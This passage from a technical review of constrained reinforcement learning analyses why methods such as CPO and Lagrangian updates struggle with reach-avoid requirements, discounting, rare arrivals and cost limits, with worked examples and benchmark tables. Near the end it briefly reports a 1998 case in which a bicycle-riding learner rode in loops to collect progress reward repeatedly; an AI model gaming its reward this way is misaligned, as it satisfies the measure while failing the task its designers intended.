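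The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because Lagrangian methods also work with estimates. They may cope better because they carry the multiplier over from round to round. Suppose CPO overestimates the cost gradient by a factor of two, so that each update removes only half of the excess cost, and the reward part of each update adds one unit of cost that the estimate misses. The excess then settles at 2 units, where each update removes one unit and adds one. A Lagrangian method with similar errors would keep raising its multiplier while any excess remained, so it could not settle there. Ray and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their results.

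Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) point out in *GUARD* that CPO has a bound on its worst constraint violation, while TRPO-Lagrangian has no guarantee of meeting its constraint. Yet TRPO-Lagrangian kept the cost limit better in Safety Gym, so CPO's theoretical guarantee evidently did not help much. This is less surprising given how loose CPO's bound is at ordinary step sizes.

GUARD, a later benchmark, adds robots such as drones and arms, and tasks such as chasing and defending. It also makes comparisons fairer by building all of its constrained methods on TRPO, with the same network design and training procedure, so any difference in results should come from how each method handles safety. Safety Gym also includes two constrained methods built on TRPO, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, and their results differ as much as those of CPO and PPO-Lagrangian.

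Reinforcement learning can therefore handle cumulative costs fairly well, but this is due more to the type of constraint than to CPO. Cost data are plentiful enough that even a simple penalty with an adjustable weight can keep costs near the limit. CPO's more elaborate calculation did not improve on this simple method in Safety Gym.

### Newer methods

Researchers have since concentrated on what happens during training. Milosevic and colleagues, whose method makes the policy turn away from the limit early, measure cost regret, which adds up the amount by which the expected cost exceeds the limit in each round of training. Rounds under the limit count as zero, so they can't offset rounds over it, as they can in Safety Gym's cost rate. If the limit is 25, a policy that alternates between an average cost of 0 and one of 50 has the same cost rate as a policy that stays at 25, but its cost regret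 grows by 25 every second round while the steady policy's stays at zero. Milosevic and colleagues report that their method produces smaller violations than common methods such as CPO, with competitive returns.

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, try to make Lagrangian methods react sooner. While the policy is over the limit, their method adds a temporary amount to the multiplier:

α × excess cost / (length of the cost gradient)².

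Here α is a fraction between 0 and 1. Dividing by the squared length of the gradient makes the correction proportional to the distance between the current parameters and the limit. In the ten-decision example with a limit of 3 units, a policy at θ = 0.5 has an excess of 2 and a gradient of 10, so the distance is 2/10 = 0.2, and lowering θ by that amount gives exactly 0.3. Where the cost changes slowly with the parameters, the gradient is shorter and the correction is larger. The extra amount disappears once the policy is within the limit, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

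Belouadah and colleagues measure how quickly a policy gets back within the cost limit after exceeding it, how much reward it retains while recovering, and how often it exceeds the limit during training. They report faster recovery and higher returns within the limit than earlier Lagrangian and penalty methods. Their use of a recovery-time metric in 2026 suggests that policies still regularly exceed the limit during training.

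Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, drop the cost budget. Their method, CCPO, learns to estimate how soon and how severely a policy will violate a constraint from a given state. When the update that would raise the reward conflicts with the one that would lower this risk, CCPO removes the conflicting part of each. They compared it with seven other methods on four tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a newer benchmark, with five random seeds each. The results for four of the methods, with the violation rate first and the return second, were:

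| Method | PointGoal | CarGoal | DoggoGoal | RacecarGoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 50.2% / 22.4 | 46.9% / 12.7 | 4.8% / 25.7 | 26.1% / 17.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 46.5% / 19.3 | 48.5% / 25.8 | 3.3% / 21.9 | 17.6% / 3.3 |
| P3O | 17.4% / 6.8 | 12.6% / 7.8 | 1.8% / 18.2 | 7.3% / 0.6 |
| CCPO | 4.9% / 23.7 | 0.5% / 28.6 | 0.3% / 25.1 | 4.5% / 13.9 |

P3O uses a penalty whose weight the designer sets. It had fewer violations than CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, but much lower reward on every task except DoggoGoal. CCPO had the fewest violations of these four methods on every task. Its return suffered mainly on RacecarGoal, where it was 22 per cent lower than CPO's.

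CPO and PPO-Lagrangian may have kept within their budgets on average, even with violation rates of about 50 per cent. Hao and colleagues neither define the violation rate nor give the cost limit they set for these methods. If the rate counts episodes that cost more than the limit, a method that holds the average exactly at the limit could easily have a rate of about 50 per cent, because roughly half of its episodes would exceed it. If the rate counts episodes with any unsafe step, a budget above zero allows such episodes. Either way, the rate favours CCPO, which tries to prevent violations altogether, over methods that only try to control an average.

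In Hao and colleagues' other test, which has a clearer standard, a car approaching an obstacle must brake in time. They checked each trained policy from 15 combinations of starting distance and speed. CPO stopped in time from all 15, but its task cost, which penalises harsh braking among other things, averaged 39 per cent above the optimum. CCPO also stopped every time, with an average task cost 1 per cent above the optimum. PPO-Lagrangian and P3O each failed from at least one start. This reverses the order from Safety Gym, but the braking problem is far simpler, with two state variables and one control, so the result is consistent with Ray and colleagues' view that CPO's difficulties come from harder tasks.

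All three newer comparisons come from the people who invented the winning method. CPO's history is a reason for caution about such results, since its success in 2017 did not carry over to Safety Gym.

### What a kept limit allows

A policy that keeps Safety Gym's limit of 25 can still have some terrible rollouts. The following three policies all have an average cost of 25 per episode:

| Policy | Average cost | Average over the worst fortieth of rollouts |
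|---|---|---|
| Every rollout costs 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Nine in ten cost 0, one in ten costs 250 | 25 | 250 |
| 39 in 40 cost 0, one in 40 is unsafe at all 1,000 steps | 25 | 1,000 |

Under an ordinary CMDP constraint, the three count as equally safe. The constraint limits how often bad rollouts can occur to some extent, because costs cannot be negative. With an average of 25, at most one rollout in ten can cost 250 or more, and at most one in 40 can cost 1,000 or more. A designer who needs a stronger assurance can limit the average cost of the worst rollouts, shown in the last column. Ray and colleagues mention this as a possible extension of the CMDP, but their experiments limit only the ordinary average.

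The limit also permits many violations in total. Ray and colleagues trained the point robot and the car for 10 million steps each. A training run with an average cost of exactly 25 per episode would satisfy the constraint despite including 250,000 unsafe steps. Doggo trained for ten times as long, so it would be allowed 2.5 million. These violations do no harm in a simulator, but they would be unacceptable if each unsafe step meant hitting a person.

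Setting the cost limit to zero works badly with these methods. Because the cost is never negative, a Lagrangian multiplier with a limit of zero can rise but never fall, so a few early accidents can leave the policy with a permanently high penalty. Belouadah and colleagues assume in their analysis that some policy has a cost strictly below the limit, which is impossible when the limit is zero. The trust regions of Milosevic and colleagues also require a margin below the limit. Hao and colleagues note that learning also becomes harder as violations become rarer.

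## Can a reach requirement be written as a cumulative cost?

A reach requirement can be written as a cumulative cost if later costs count as much as earlier ones. Rewarding the policy only when it first reaches the target turns the requirement P(T < ∞) ≥ p into an ordinary CMDP constraint. But CPO and most related methods discount later costs, and with discounting the same reward expresses a different requirement. The structure of the reach-avoid problem in So et al. is, by their description, incompatible with current methods. Part of that objection applies to any CMDP, and the rest depends on how they formulated their problem as one.

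### Paying for the first arrival

Suppose that a rollout incurs a cost of −1 when it first enters the target set and no cost at any other time. Its total is −1 if it arrives and 0 if it never does, so the average total is minus the probability of arrival:

E[Σ c_t] = −P(T < ∞).

The requirement P(T < ∞) ≥ p then becomes E[Σ c_t] ≤ −p, which is a CMDP constraint with the limit d = −p. The violation that CPO computes in each round is p − P(T < ∞), the shortfall in the probability of arrival. In the ten-decision example, the policy would receive a cost of −1 at the tenth advance in a row. Its expected cost would be −θ^10, and a limit of −0.9 would again require a θ of about 0.9895.

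The cumulative cost must count only the first arrival, but a cost in a Markov decision process can depend only on the current state and action. One solution is to make the target absorbing, so that a rollout that enters it stays there and incurs no further costs. If the robot has to carry on working after it reaches the dock, the designer can instead add a bit to the state that records whether the rollout has already arrived.

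Chow and colleagues use such a bit to limit the probability of entering a hazardous region. Their bit starts at 1 and changes permanently to 0 after the first visit. They multiply the cost of being in the region by this bit, so only the first visit counts and the expected total equals the probability of ever entering. The same construction works for a target if the cost's sign is reversed. Their method assumes non-negative costs, but a target with a deadline of N steps can meet that assumption by using a cost of 1 at step N if the bit shows that the rollout has not arrived. The constraint is then P(T > N) ≤ 1 − p.

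Without the bit, the cost would count visits. Chow and colleagues point out that this is conservative for hazards, because the expected number of visits is at least as large as the probability of a visit. Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately count unsafe steps because the count gives the learner more information than a single pass or fail for the episode. For a target, however, counting visits can overstate how often the policy reaches it. If one rollout in ten reaches the dock and stays there for ten steps, the average is one visit per rollout, although nine rollouts in ten never arrive.

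The only other change needed for a reach-avoid requirement is to make the unsafe set absorbing too, with zero cost for entering it. A rollout that becomes unsafe can then no longer receive the −1, so the expected total cost is minus the probability of reaching the target safely.

### Choosing once per rollout

Another way to avoid discounting is to use the long-run average reward. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) gives a reward of 1 for every step in an absorbing target. A rollout that arrives at step 200 has spent 80 per cent of its first thousand steps there and 99.98 per cent of its first million. Its average reward therefore tends to 1, while a rollout that never arrives averages 0. The long-run average over all rollouts equals the probability of reaching the target.

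Wagner and colleagues apply this to a problem with two targets. The policy must reach one target with at least a given probability and maximise the probability of reaching the other. Both probabilities are average rewards, so known results for constrained average-reward problems carry over. One result is that, if any policy meets the constraint, some optimal policy is a mixture of two deterministic policies. The agent picks one of them at random before it starts and follows it for the whole rollout. The coin-tossing policy in the ten-decision example is such a mixture.

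Researchers in model checking, who verify properties of systems mathematically, studied problems with several such requirements long before deep reinforcement learning. Wagner and colleagues credit *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008), by Etessami and colleagues, with showing that the two-target problem also has a best policy that chooses actions randomly, with probabilities that depend only on the current state.

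This is no longer true when the policy must limit its probability of entering an unsafe set. In an example from Wagner and colleagues, the agent can wait in a safe state or take an action that leads to the target or the unsafe set with equal probability. If at most 10 per cent of rollouts may be unsafe, the agent should act in 20 per cent of rollouts and wait forever in the rest. It must make this random choice once and keep to it, because a policy that chooses again at random at every step will eventually act.

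When the designer knows the transition probabilities and the problem is small, a linear programme can handle cost and arrival together. Its unknowns are ρ(x, a), the expected number of times per rollout that the policy takes action a in state x. The expected cost is Σ ρ(x, a)·c(x, a), and the probability of arrival is Σ ρ(x, a)·P(target | x, a), with both sums over the states outside the absorbing target. Both are linear in ρ, so a minimum probability of arrival and a maximum energy use are both linear constraints. Chow and colleagues describe this programme for ordinary CMDPs and note that it handles only finite problems and needs a lot of computation for large ones.

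### What discounting does to arrival

With a discount factor γ, a payment at time T counts for only γ^T, and the expected total changes from −P(T < ∞) to −E[γ^T]. Late arrivals count for less, and those that never happen still count for nothing. Two policies show the effect at γ = 0.99:

| Policy | Probability of arrival | E[γ^T] |
|---|---|---|
| Always arrives, after 200 steps | 1 | 0.13 |
| Arrives after 50 steps in half of rollouts, otherwise never | 0.5 | 0.30 |

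The policy that fails half of the time satisfies the constraint E[γ^T] ≥ 0.25, but the policy that never fails does not. This is because E[γ^T] is the probability that the robot would arrive if every step carried a 1 per cent risk of ending the rollout. Under that risk, the robot would be more likely to arrive if it took the short route, despite the higher failure rate.

E[γ^T] is never more than the probability of arrival, because γ^T is never more than 1. Any policy that satisfies E[γ^T] ≥ 0.9 therefore arrives in at least 90 per cent of rollouts. However, at γ = 0.99 no policy can satisfy this constraint if the target is more than ten steps away, because 0.99^11 is already below 0.9. In the ten-decision example, a policy that always arrives scores 0.904. To score at least 0.9, a policy can hold in only about one of every 2,000 decisions, compared with one in 95 without discounting. If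 the target were further away, CPO would keep taking recovery steps even if the policy always arrived.

Relaxing the limit doesn't solve the problem. A limit just loose enough to accept a policy that always arrives after 200 steps also accepts one that arrives after 50 steps in only 22 per cent of rollouts. Raising γ works better, but γ has to be about 0.9995 for a policy that always arrives after 200 steps to score 0.9. The factor 1/(1 − γ)² in CPO's bound on the new policy's cost is then about 360 times as large as at γ = 0.99, where the bound was already too loose to be useful.

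Changing the reward cannot fix this in general. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that for some sets of states and actions, no discounted reward chosen without knowing the transition probabilities can guarantee that the best-scoring policy is the one most likely to reach the target. This holds even for rewards that depend on the whole history of the rollout.

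In the proof, the agent chooses between a fast route and a slow one. The fast route leads straight to the target but may fail. The slow route leads to a waiting state, which the agent leaves for the target with some probability at each step. If that probability is zero, the agent never reaches the target by the slow route, so a reliable fast route must earn more reward by some margin. Because of discounting, the total reward after a certain step is worth less than half of this margin. Now suppose the probability of leaving the waiting state is tiny but positive. The agent is then certain to reach the target eventually by the slow route, but it will almost always still be waiting at that step, so the slow route's discounted reward hardly changes. A fast route that fails very occasionally therefore still scores higher, even though it is less likely to reach the target.

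With a reward of 1 for arrival and γ = 0.99, a fast route that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.89. A slow route that is certain to succeed eventually, but leaves the waiting state with probability 0.001 per step, scores about 0.09.

The theorem applies when the reward and γ must be chosen before the transition probabilities are known. For any one finite problem, a γ close enough to 1 favours the policy most likely to reach the target, but how close it must be depends on those probabilities. Alur and colleagues note that some published methods are correct for some value of a parameter such as γ but give no way to calculate that value. They also prove that the long-run average reward avoids this problem for reach requirements, which agrees with the later result of Wagner and colleagues.

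The obvious compromise is to discount the reward but not the term for reaching the target. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, study a problem of this type, in which the policy must maximise a discounted reward while keeping the undiscounted probability of ever reaching an unsafe state below a threshold. They point out that with two different discount factors, an optimal memoryless policy may not exist.

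With a reach requirement, there may be no best policy. Suppose a robot earns one point for every step it works, nothing once it has docked, and must eventually dock with probability 1. If it docks with probability 0.001 at each step, it is certain to arrive, and its expected discounted reward at γ = 0.99 is about 91. Lowering the probability to 0.0001 raises the reward to about 99, and lowering it to zero would raise the reward to 100, but then the robot would never dock. For any policy that meets the requirement, there is another that docks later on average and earns more. Requiring the robot to dock by a deadline removes this problem.

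### Learning without a deadline

Even when the requirement is written correctly, no amount of experience may be enough to meet it. Theorists usually ask for a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. An algorithm has this guarantee if it returns a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of samples that depends only on the size of the problem and the accuracy required. Such algorithms exist for discounted rewards.

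Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, show that no such guarantee exists for reaching a target without a deadline. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a notation for requirements such as "always" and "eventually". They prove that an LTL requirement is learnable with such a guarantee only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether a rollout has met it. Neither "eventually reach the target" nor "never enter the unsafe set" meets this condition. Alur and colleagues independently proved that no such guarantee exists for either requirement.

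Two environments are enough for the argument. In each, the agent starts in a waiting state with two actions. One action leads to the target with probability p, the other leads to a dead end with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays in the waiting state. The environments differ only in which action is which. An agent that knew which environment it was in would reach the target with certainty, but until it has seen one of these rare transitions, it can only guess. With p = 0.001 and 100 attempts, the chance that it has seen a transition is less than 10 per cent.

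Yang and colleagues derive a minimum number of samples from this example:

N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

For 95 per cent reliability, N must be at least 22 if p is 0.1, about 2,300 if p is 0.001, and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. The agent doesn't know p, so no number of samples chosen in advance is enough. The result holds even if the algorithm can try any action in any state of a simulator without having to reach that state first. Yang and colleagues also ran existing algorithms on these two environments with values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001. The number of samples needed to find a nearly optimal policy nine times in ten rose steeply as p fell.

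A deadline makes the problem learnable by making rare transitions unimportant. If p is one in a million and the agent has 100 steps, even the right action reaches the target in only about one rollout in 10,000, so an agent that picks the wrong action scores almost as well. Discounting has the same effect, since at γ = 0.99 the right action scores only about 0.0001. It gives almost no weight to what happens late, which makes the problem learnable but also misstates the requirement.

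A guarantee is also possible if the designer knows the smallest transition probability in advance. Wagner and colleagues instead assume a known bound B on the average time before a rollout settles into the states where it will remain. Their algorithm then needs on the order of B/ε² samples per state and action, ignoring logarithmic factors, and they prove that this is close to the minimum. In the example with two environments, the average time is 1/p, so the bound rules out values of p below 1/B.

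Researchers are still working on the case without a deadline. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) claims asymptotic optimality in its full title, which is weaker than a PAC guarantee because it concerns the limit of endless training. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) restricts the problem to environments without maximal end components, regions where a policy can circulate forever.

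With a deadline, a trained policy is also easy to check. Belzner and Wirsing initially assume that every success probability is equally likely, then update this after each episode. Under their formula, 28 arrivals in 28 rollouts are enough for 95 per cent confidence that the policy reaches the target at least nine times in ten. Training episodes nearly always have a fixed length, so the impossibility results don't explain why CPO misses targets in experiments. They do mean that success within a 1,000-step episode doesn't guarantee that a policy meets a requirement with no time limit.

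### A counterexample with two starts

A CMDP constraint also averages over start states. So and colleagues use a small problem with two starts to argue that CMDP methods cannot solve minimum-cost reach-avoid problems. Half of the rollouts start at A and half at B, and each consists of a single move:

| Start | Move | Result | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left | Reaches a goal | 10 | 10 |
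| A | Right | Reaches a goal | 20 | 20 |
| B | Left | Reaches a goal | 30 | 20 |
| B | Right | Reaches no goal | 0 | 0 |

The aim is to reach a goal from both starts at the lowest cost. The optimal policy moves left from both, with an average cost of ½ × 10 + ½ × 30 = 20. The rewards are not part of this aim, but So and colleagues add them to turn the problem into a CMDP with a limit on the average cost.

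Let p_A and p_B be the probabilities of moving left from A and B. The average reward is 10 − 5p_A + 10p_B and the average cost is 10 − 5p_A + 15p_B. With a cost limit of 20, the best choice is p_A = 0 and p_B = 2/3, which earns 10 + 10 × 2/3 = 16.67. So and colleagues report 23.33, which omits the factor of one half for start B. Their conclusion still holds, because the correct policy earns only 15. The CMDP solution takes the higher-cost route from A and fails to reach a goal in a third of rollouts from B.

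No other cost limit gives the right policy either. With a limit between 10 and 25, the CMDP solution always moves right from A and moves left from B as often as the limit allows. With a limit of 25 or more, it always reaches a goal, but at an average cost of 25 instead of 20. Replacing the limit with a fixed penalty w per unit of cost also fails, because the policy moves left from A only if w is above 1 and left from B only if w is below 2/3.

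So and colleagues acknowledge that this is only one choice of reward, but say that constructing a suitable one requires knowing the best policy beforehand. Their example doesn't require that knowledge. The problem arises because the higher-cost goal at A earns twice the reward of the lower-cost one. If every goal earns the same reward M, and the policy maximises reward minus cost, it moves left from A whatever M is, and left from B whenever M is above 30. The designer needs only a rough upper limit on the cost of reaching a goal. Choosing M is harder when outcomes are random, because M must then be large enough for even a small increase in the probability of reaching a goal to outweigh the added cost.

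Equal rewards also fix the version with a cost limit, but only if the limit is exactly 20. With a lower limit, the policy sometimes does not reach a goal from B, and with a higher one, it can take the high-cost route from A at least some of the time. This supports So and colleagues' more general objection that a designer who rewards arrival and limits the cost has to know the right limit. They note that separate limits for the two starts, 10 for A and at least 30 for B, would also recover the right policy, but setting them would require knowing the smallest cost of reaching a goal from each start. Their method, RC-PPO, learns these limits during training.

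### Reversing the roles

The original problem minimises cost and treats arrival as a constraint, and an undiscounted CMDP can do the same. In the two-start example, rollouts from A always reach a goal, so the probability of arrival is ½ + ½p_B. Requiring this probability to be 1 forces p_B = 1. Cost is then lowest when p_A = 1, which gives the right policy. The designer doesn't need a reward for each goal or a cost cap.

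With a lower threshold, averaging over the starts becomes a problem. If the probability of arrival only has to be 0.9, the cheapest policy has p_A = 1 and p_B = 0.8. It saves 3 units of cost on average by failing in a fifth of rollouts from B, while all rollouts from A succeed. With a threshold of 0.5 it would never reach a goal from B. The different ways of writing the problem lead to these policies:

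| Problem | p_A | p_B | Average cost | Probability of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise So and colleagues' reward, cost at most 20 | 0 | 2/3 | 20 | 0.83 |
| Maximise So and colleagues' reward, cost at most 25 | 0 | 1 | 25 | 1 |
| Maximise arrivals, cost at most 20 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| Minimise cost, arrival at least 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| Minimise cost, arrival at least 0.9 on average | 1 | 0.8 | 17 | 0.9 |
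| Minimise cost, arrival at least 0.9 from each start | 1 | 0.9 | 18.5 | 0.95 |

If a constraint allows some failures, a policy that minimises cost will fail from the starts where failing saves the most, which are usually those from which the target is hardest to reach. With two starts, A and B, the designer can prevent this by constraining arrival from each separately, with its own cost and limit. A robot that can start anywhere in a room would need a constraint for every position. Pan and colleagues impose this stricter kind of requirement by applying their threshold state by state.

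The theory often assumes a single start state, which can hide the difference. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that one can always replace a distribution over start states with a new initial state that leads to each of them with its original probability. This replacement is exact for a CMDP only because a CMDP constraint is already an average. A threshold of 0.9 at the new initial state still permits a policy that fails in a fifth of rollouts from B.

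### Which objections depend on the formulation

The two obstacles that So and colleagues see to writing the problem as a CMDP are the variable rollout length and the goal condition at the last step. An absorbing target with no further costs removes both, because costs stop accumulating at T, whenever that is, and the −1 marks the arrival. Minimising the expected cost subject to a probability of safe arrival of 1 is then an undiscounted CMDP.

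The claim that a CMDP cannot express a reach requirement is therefore too broad. The two-start counterexample shows that rewarding arrival and capping cost can fail, particularly when rewards are unequal, but it doesn't apply to a CMDP that constrains arrival. Other difficulties remain whatever rewards the designer chooses. Discounting favours early arrival over reliable arrival. A single threshold below 1 lets reliable arrival from easy starts offset failures from hard ones. Without a deadline, no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy in every environment after a fixed number of samples.

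Setting the threshold to 1 prevents easy starts from making up for hard ones, but it also sets a limit of zero on the probability of failure. This leaves no margin and causes the same problems as a cost limit of zero. A threshold of 0.99 leaves a margin, but if the starts are equally likely, it also lets the policy fail in one of every 50 rollouts from B.

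## Why does the gradient fail when the target is rarely reached?

An untrained policy is usually far from meeting an arrival constraint. To correct this, CPO has to follow the gradient of the arrival probability, which it estimates from the current policy's rollouts. When arrivals are rare, most batches of rollouts contain no arrivals, and so no information about how to produce one. The gradient is also tiny, but CPO can cope with that.

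### Nine updates with exact gradients

In the ten-decision example, the constraint is θ^10 ≥ 0.9. At θ = 0.5, the policy reaches the target about once in a thousand rollouts, so the violation c is about 0.899. The slope of θ^10 is 10θ^9, or about 0.02. Removing the violation at that slope would require increasing θ by about 46, but θ is a probability and cannot exceed 1. The trust region allows an increase of at most 0.071, so CPO is in recovery from the first update.

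With a single parameter, the length of the recovery step simplifies to √(2δ/H). The size of the gradient cancels out, so a nearly flat slope produces as long a step as a steep one. With exact gradients and δ = 0.01, training goes like this:

| Update | θ before | Probability of arrival before | Increase the linearised constraint asks for | Largest allowed increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.001 | 46 | 0.071 |
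| 3 | 0.641 | 0.012 | 4.9 | 0.068 |
| 5 | 0.773 | 0.076 | 0.84 | 0.059 |
| 7 | 0.885 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.045 |
| 9 | 0.966 | 0.71 | 0.0261 | 0.0256 |

The ninth recovery step takes θ to 0.992 and the probability of arrival to 0.92, which meets the constraint. As before, the calculation omits the line search, which would add a few updates.

Doubling the task's length to twenty decisions barely changes the number of updates CPO would need with exact gradients. It would still need only ten, even though the policy at first reaches the target about once in a million rollouts and the linearised constraint requires an increase of about 24,000.

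### What a batch of rollouts contains

Suppose CPO estimates the gradient from 100 rollouts per update. The probability that none of them reaches the target is (1 − 1/1024)^100, or about 91 per cent. Every rollout in such a batch has a cost of 0, so the sampled gradient is zero.

Ten rollouts were enough to estimate the energy gradient with a standard error of about 10 per cent. For the arrival gradient, a rollout contributes 20 if it reaches the target and 0 otherwise, and the average is only 0.02. Estimating that average with the same percentage error takes about 100,000 rollouts.

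CPO doesn't need that much precision here, because a recovery step depends only on the gradient's direction. One arrival is enough to show that θ should rise. The first arrival takes about 11 batches on average, and each step makes the next arrival more likely. If the policy stayed the same after every batch with no arrivals, it would meet the constraint after a little over 20 batches on average.

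With twenty decisions, however, the first arrival would take about 10,000 batches, and with thirty, about ten million. Each extra decision doubles the number of rollouts CPO needs before its first useful update, although the number of updates it needs hardly changes. CPO therefore fails because its rollouts so rarely reach the target, not because of the shape of the constraint or the size of the trust region.

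The problem is worse when the policy is a neural network, because one successful rollout is not enough to determine the right direction for the update. An update based on that rollout alone makes every action in it more likely, including those that had nothing to do with reaching the target.

When a danger is rare, a batch may also contain no rollout that enters the unsafe set. The measured cost is then zero, and the policy appears to meet its limit. This may be wrong, but CPO can still increase the reward. When no rollout reaches the target, however, the measured violation is as large as it can be, and CPO has to correct it without any data on how to do so.

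### What the software does with an empty batch

The source code of OmniSafe (2023), a library of safe reinforcement learning methods, treats these two situations differently. If the cost gradient is close to zero and the policy is within its limit, the program makes an ordinary TRPO update and ignores the cost. If the policy is over the limit, the program takes a recovery step, which a comment in the code describes as an attempt to "fail gracefully". The step is

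x = −√(2δ/(s + 10⁻⁸))·H⁻¹b,

where s is bᵀH⁻¹b, as before, and the small constant prevents division by zero. If b is exactly zero, so is the step. The policy stays the same, and the next batch is just as likely to be empty.

In practice b will rarely be exactly zero. CPO usually computes cost advantages using a critic, a neural network that predicts future costs, and the critic's predictions are slightly wrong even when every recorded cost is zero. The step above uses a fraction s/(s + 10⁻⁸) of the allowed KL divergence, which is half when s is 10⁻⁸ and 99 per cent when s is 10⁻⁶. In the ten-decision example, a gradient of only 0.0002 gives an s of 10⁻⁸. A small error in the critic can therefore set the direction of an almost full-length step.

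This is a deduction from the code, not an experimental result. The line search would be unlikely to catch the error because it checks the predicted change in cost using the same advantages that produced the step, and it doesn't check the reward while the policy is over the limit. If the first step went the wrong way, θ would fall to 0.43 and the policy would reach the target only once in about 4,700 rollouts.

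*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) addresses learned critics that predict too little cost. Its method keeps a memory of unsafe states and adds an extra cost in the regions around them. A similar memory of arrivals would stay empty until the policy first reached the target. Achiam and colleagues used a network that predicts danger to smooth out rare costs, but a similar network could not learn to predict arrivals from data that contain none.

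### Starting far outside the limit

Achiam and colleagues introduced the recovery step to repair policies that approximation errors had pushed over the limit. When the constraint requires reaching the target, the recovery step is the normal update until the policy has almost solved the task. All nine updates in the table are recovery steps.

A recovery step that uses only the cost gradient makes no use of the reward, even if the reward contains useful information, such as a point for each advance towards the target. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), which presents a method for constraints on long-run averages, uses both the reward and cost gradients in its recovery step so that the policy loses less reward while it recovers. For an arrival constraint, this would help if the reward encouraged progress, but it would do harm if the reward were for saving energy.

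CPO's bound on the cost of the next policy doesn't apply either, because none of the nine updates solves the constrained problem. The method of Tangri and Calliess is limited in the same way, since its worst-case bound covers only the normal update. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) name the initial policy as one reason trust-region methods often produce infeasible policies, in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

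OmniSafe's *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* describes a related method that does have a bound for updates from an infeasible policy, but the bound includes the term c²/(2s), which grows as the gradient shrinks. In the ten-decision example, this term is about 4,200 at the start and is added to a δ of 0.01, so the bound is useless for a policy that rarely reaches the target.

Starting from a feasible policy could avoid these difficulties, but a policy that satisfies an arrival constraint already reaches the target as often as required. Someone must therefore have solved the hardest part of the problem by other means, perhaps with a hand-written controller.

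### Why a larger multiplier doesn't help

A Lagrangian method raises its multiplier λ when the policy reaches the target too rarely. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a constraint violation of 0.9, λ rises by 0.09 per round. But λ multiplies the arrival gradient, which is zero in a batch where no trajectory reaches the target, so the policy is then updated using the reward alone.

When a batch contains no arrivals, the update can make the policy less likely to reach the target. Suppose that the reward is minus the energy used, and that each update moves to the edge of the trust region, as in Achiam and colleagues' version of the method. In 88 per cent of training runs, the first three batches contain no arrivals. The three updates then save energy by lowering θ from 0.5 to 0.29, where the policy reaches the target about four times in a million rollouts.

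An early arrival wouldn't prevent this failure either. At θ = 0.5, one arrival in a batch of 100 gives an estimated arrival gradient of 0.2, while the energy gradient is 10. The weighted arrival gradient exceeds the energy gradient only if λ is above 50, which takes more than 500 rounds.

The temporary correction of Belouadah and colleagues, which is stronger where the constraint is flat, would help if the gradient were small but accurately measured. However, it only changes how far the policy moves along the estimated gradient. If no trajectory in a batch reaches the target, the policy still has no direction to move in, and if the estimate is noisy, the policy takes a large step in an arbitrary direction.

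### Rewarding arrival instead

The usual alternative is to put arrival in the reward and energy in the constraint. A policy that seldom arrives can then still be feasible, but the reward for arrival is as rare as the constraint's −1 was, so the reward gradient is zero in most batches. These batches provide plenty of information about energy use but almost none about how to arrive.

An untrained robot often wastes energy on movements that don't bring it closer to the target, so it may exceed even an energy limit high enough for the whole trip. CPO's first updates then reduce energy use, most easily by making the robot move less. Once the robot is within the limit, a batch in which it never reaches the target doesn't push it to start moving again. A limit too low for any policy to meet also destabilises training, according to So and colleagues.

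Adding the two aims together can create a stronger incentive to stay still. Suppose that arrival adds M points to the score and each unit of energy subtracts one. The expected score is Mθ^10 − 10θ, so always advancing beats never advancing whenever M is above 10. But the slope at θ = 0.5 is positive only if M is above 512. With M = 100, always advancing would score 90, yet any policy that starts below θ = 0.6 improves its score by advancing less. Even exact gradients lead it to a standstill, so here the shape of the objective is a problem as well as the lack of data.

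Pan and colleagues warn that when the learning signal appears only at the target, an agent minimising cost may learn to stay near its start and stop exploring routes to the target.

### Distance as a cost

Making the cost depend on the distance to the target lets the policy learn from every rollout, including those that never reach the target. But a policy can keep the total distance cost within its limit without ever reaching the target.

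Suppose that a robot starts ten cells from its target, can move one cell per step, and incurs a cost equal to its remaining distance at each of 100 steps:

| Behaviour | Total distance cost | Arrives? |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the target | 55 | Yes |
| Goes to the neighbouring cell and stays there | 145 | No |
| Waits for 20 steps, then goes straight to the target | 255 | Yes |

Under a limit of 150, a robot that hovers next to the target satisfies the constraint, while one that arrives late violates it. A limit of 55 would force the robot to arrive, but the designer would need to know the length of the shortest route to choose that limit.

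An obstacle can make hovering near the target cost less than reaching it. Suppose the robot is one cell from the target but a wall stands between them, and the way round takes the robot eight cells from the target before bringing it back. The detour costs 64 in total, while staying at the wall costs 1 per step. With 50 steps left, staying costs less. With 90 steps left, the detour costs less, but its first seven moves all increase the distance to the target, so a policy that learns by small changes may never find it. Similarly, So and colleagues warn that a badly specified dense reward can create unwanted local optima.

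Rewarding progress can fail in a different way. In a case from 1998, a program learning to ride a bicycle earned reward for progress towards its goal. It learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly.

### Potential-based shaping

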